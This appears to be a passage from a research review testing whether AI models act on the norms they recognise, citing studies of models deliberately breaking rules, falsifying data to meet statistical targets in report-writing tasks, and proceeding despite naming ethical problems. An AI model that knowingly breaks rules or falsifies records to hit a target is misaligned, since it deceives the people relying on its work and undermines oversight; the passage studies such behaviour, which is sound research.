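A panel of language models judged that Grok 4.20 deliberately broke a rule in 62.8% of its runs, and that most of the other models did so in at least a quarter of theirs. The panel found no deliberate violations in Claude Opus 4.7's 80 runs. Li and colleagues then had each model judge its own runs separately. Each of the 11 models with violations labelled between 61% and 96% of its own violations as unethical.

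Two pairs of models allow a rough comparison by size:

| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 23 of 80 | 29 of 80 | 35 of 80 | 23 of 80 |
| Violations the model later recognised | 14 (61%) | 26 (90%) | 25 (71%) | 22 (96%) |
| Recognised violations, share of all runs | 17.5% | 32.5% | 31.3% | 27.5% |

In both pairs, the larger model recognised a greater share of its own violations. The larger gpt-oss model also committed slightly more violations, as the argument predicts, but the larger Qwen model committed fewer. With only 40 tasks, neither difference in violation counts is reliable. Li and colleagues think that recognition depends more on training than on capability.

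Recognising a violation afterwards does not show that the model recognised it while acting. A model judging a finished run is given the whole record and a scale for rating misconduct. While working towards a target, it may not recall the relevant rule. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens in some runs, which would make those violations more like recall failures. The recognition rate also covers only runs with violations, so a model that rated every run as misconduct would score 100%.

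*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 report from Anthropic, describes models that named the ethical problem and proceeded anyway. This is better evidence for the argument, because those models recognised the problem without needing a later prompt.

The setting can also affect whether a model follows a norm. In two of Li and colleagues' tasks, models checked whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and then wrote a report. They committed violations in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission but in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. The two tasks may differ in other ways, but the models presumably knew in both cases that falsifying data is wrong.

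### Whether values control larger models more tightly

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, present evidence against the premise that the link to output lags behind. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing on a set of 500. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that this formula predicted the answers as well as possible:

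P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 1, the model should prefer x about 76% of the time.

The formula predicted the preferences of larger models better. Linear probes also predicted the utilities from larger models' hidden states more accurately. The researchers then asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. Larger models more often named the option they had given the highest utility, and the largest did so more than 60% of the time. By these measures, internal values and choices are more closely linked in larger models.

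However, these probes were trained to predict utilities that the researchers had calculated from each model's own choices. Like Park and colleagues' prediction probe, they detect what a model will choose rather than what is right. A close link between utilities and choices therefore does not show that a model acts on its representation of human values.

A model's utilities can be far from anything people would endorse. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues note that it might deny this preference if asked. If values like these strongly controlled a model's behaviour, that would be closer to the danger Soares describes than if they were only loosely linked to it.

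Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether a model's failures are consistent or erratic. They divide its error into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose two models each break a rule in 20% of runs. The first has a 20% chance of breaking it in every situation. If following the rule scores 1 and breaking it scores 0, its average score is 0.8. Its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so variance makes up 80% of its error. The second model always breaks the rule in a fifth of situations and never in the rest, so its variance within each situation is zero and all of its error is bias. The first model follows the rule unreliably, while something consistently overrides the rule in the second model in certain situations.

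In a simple simulation, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the models' grasp of the right objective improved faster than their ability to pursue it consistently. This is close to the argument's assumption about values.

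In tests of real language models, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy exam questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as erratic as those of smaller models or more so, although that trend was noisy. The questions tested knowledge and reasoning, so the results do not show how consistently a model follows a norm. Li and colleagues ran each version of a task only once per model, so their results cannot show this either.

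Newer models do not reliably follow rules better than older ones. When Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors, the violation rate rose in four families and fell in five. For example, it rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and fell from 55.6% to 43.8% between two versions of Gemini Pro. Only the rises for GPT and Grok were clearly larger than chance would explain. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations, which also counts against the idea that what capable models recognise must only loosely guide how they act.

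### What would support or undercut the argument

A narrowing gap between the facts a model knows and the facts it states would not show that its values control its behaviour. A model that always stated what it knew could still use that knowledge to falsify a record more convincingly.

A widening gap would not show that control is getting weaker, either. Larger models may simply represent more, just as larger versions of Gemma 3 had more recall failures partly because they had stored more facts. A made-up example applies this to norms:

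| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the right action | 50% | 95% |
| Takes it, when recognised | 60% | 70% |
| Recognises it and takes it | 30% | 66.5% |
| Recognises it but does something else | 20% | 28.5% |

The larger model more often fails to do what it recognises as right, because it recognises more. But it is also more likely to act on what it recognises, and it takes the right action more than twice as often as the smaller one. The share of recognised norms that a model follows is therefore the most relevant figure, not the size of the gap.

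To measure this, researchers would need models of several sizes trained in the same way. They could probe the hidden states just before an action to see whether the model represents what a norm requires, and then record what it does. Some tests should make the norm conflict with another goal, such as meeting a target, because a model may follow a norm easily when nothing competes with it.

The argument would gain support if probes identified the required action more accurately as models grew, while the share of recognised norms that the models followed stayed flat or fell. This pattern would have to hold on new kinds of task and after researchers corrected for badly placed thresholds. The support would be stronger if reminding models of a norm did not make them more likely to follow it, since that would rule out a failure to recall the norm.

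Several results would count against it:

- Larger models follow a growing share of the norms they recognise, even when a target competes with them.
- A short reminder removes most violations, which would suggest a recall failure.
- Training on some tasks leads models to follow the same norms on very different ones, and works at least as well in larger models.
- Erasing a model's representation of a norm makes it break the norm more often, while erasing random information of the same size does not. This would show that the representation normally affects what the model does, though not that it would prevail under pressure.
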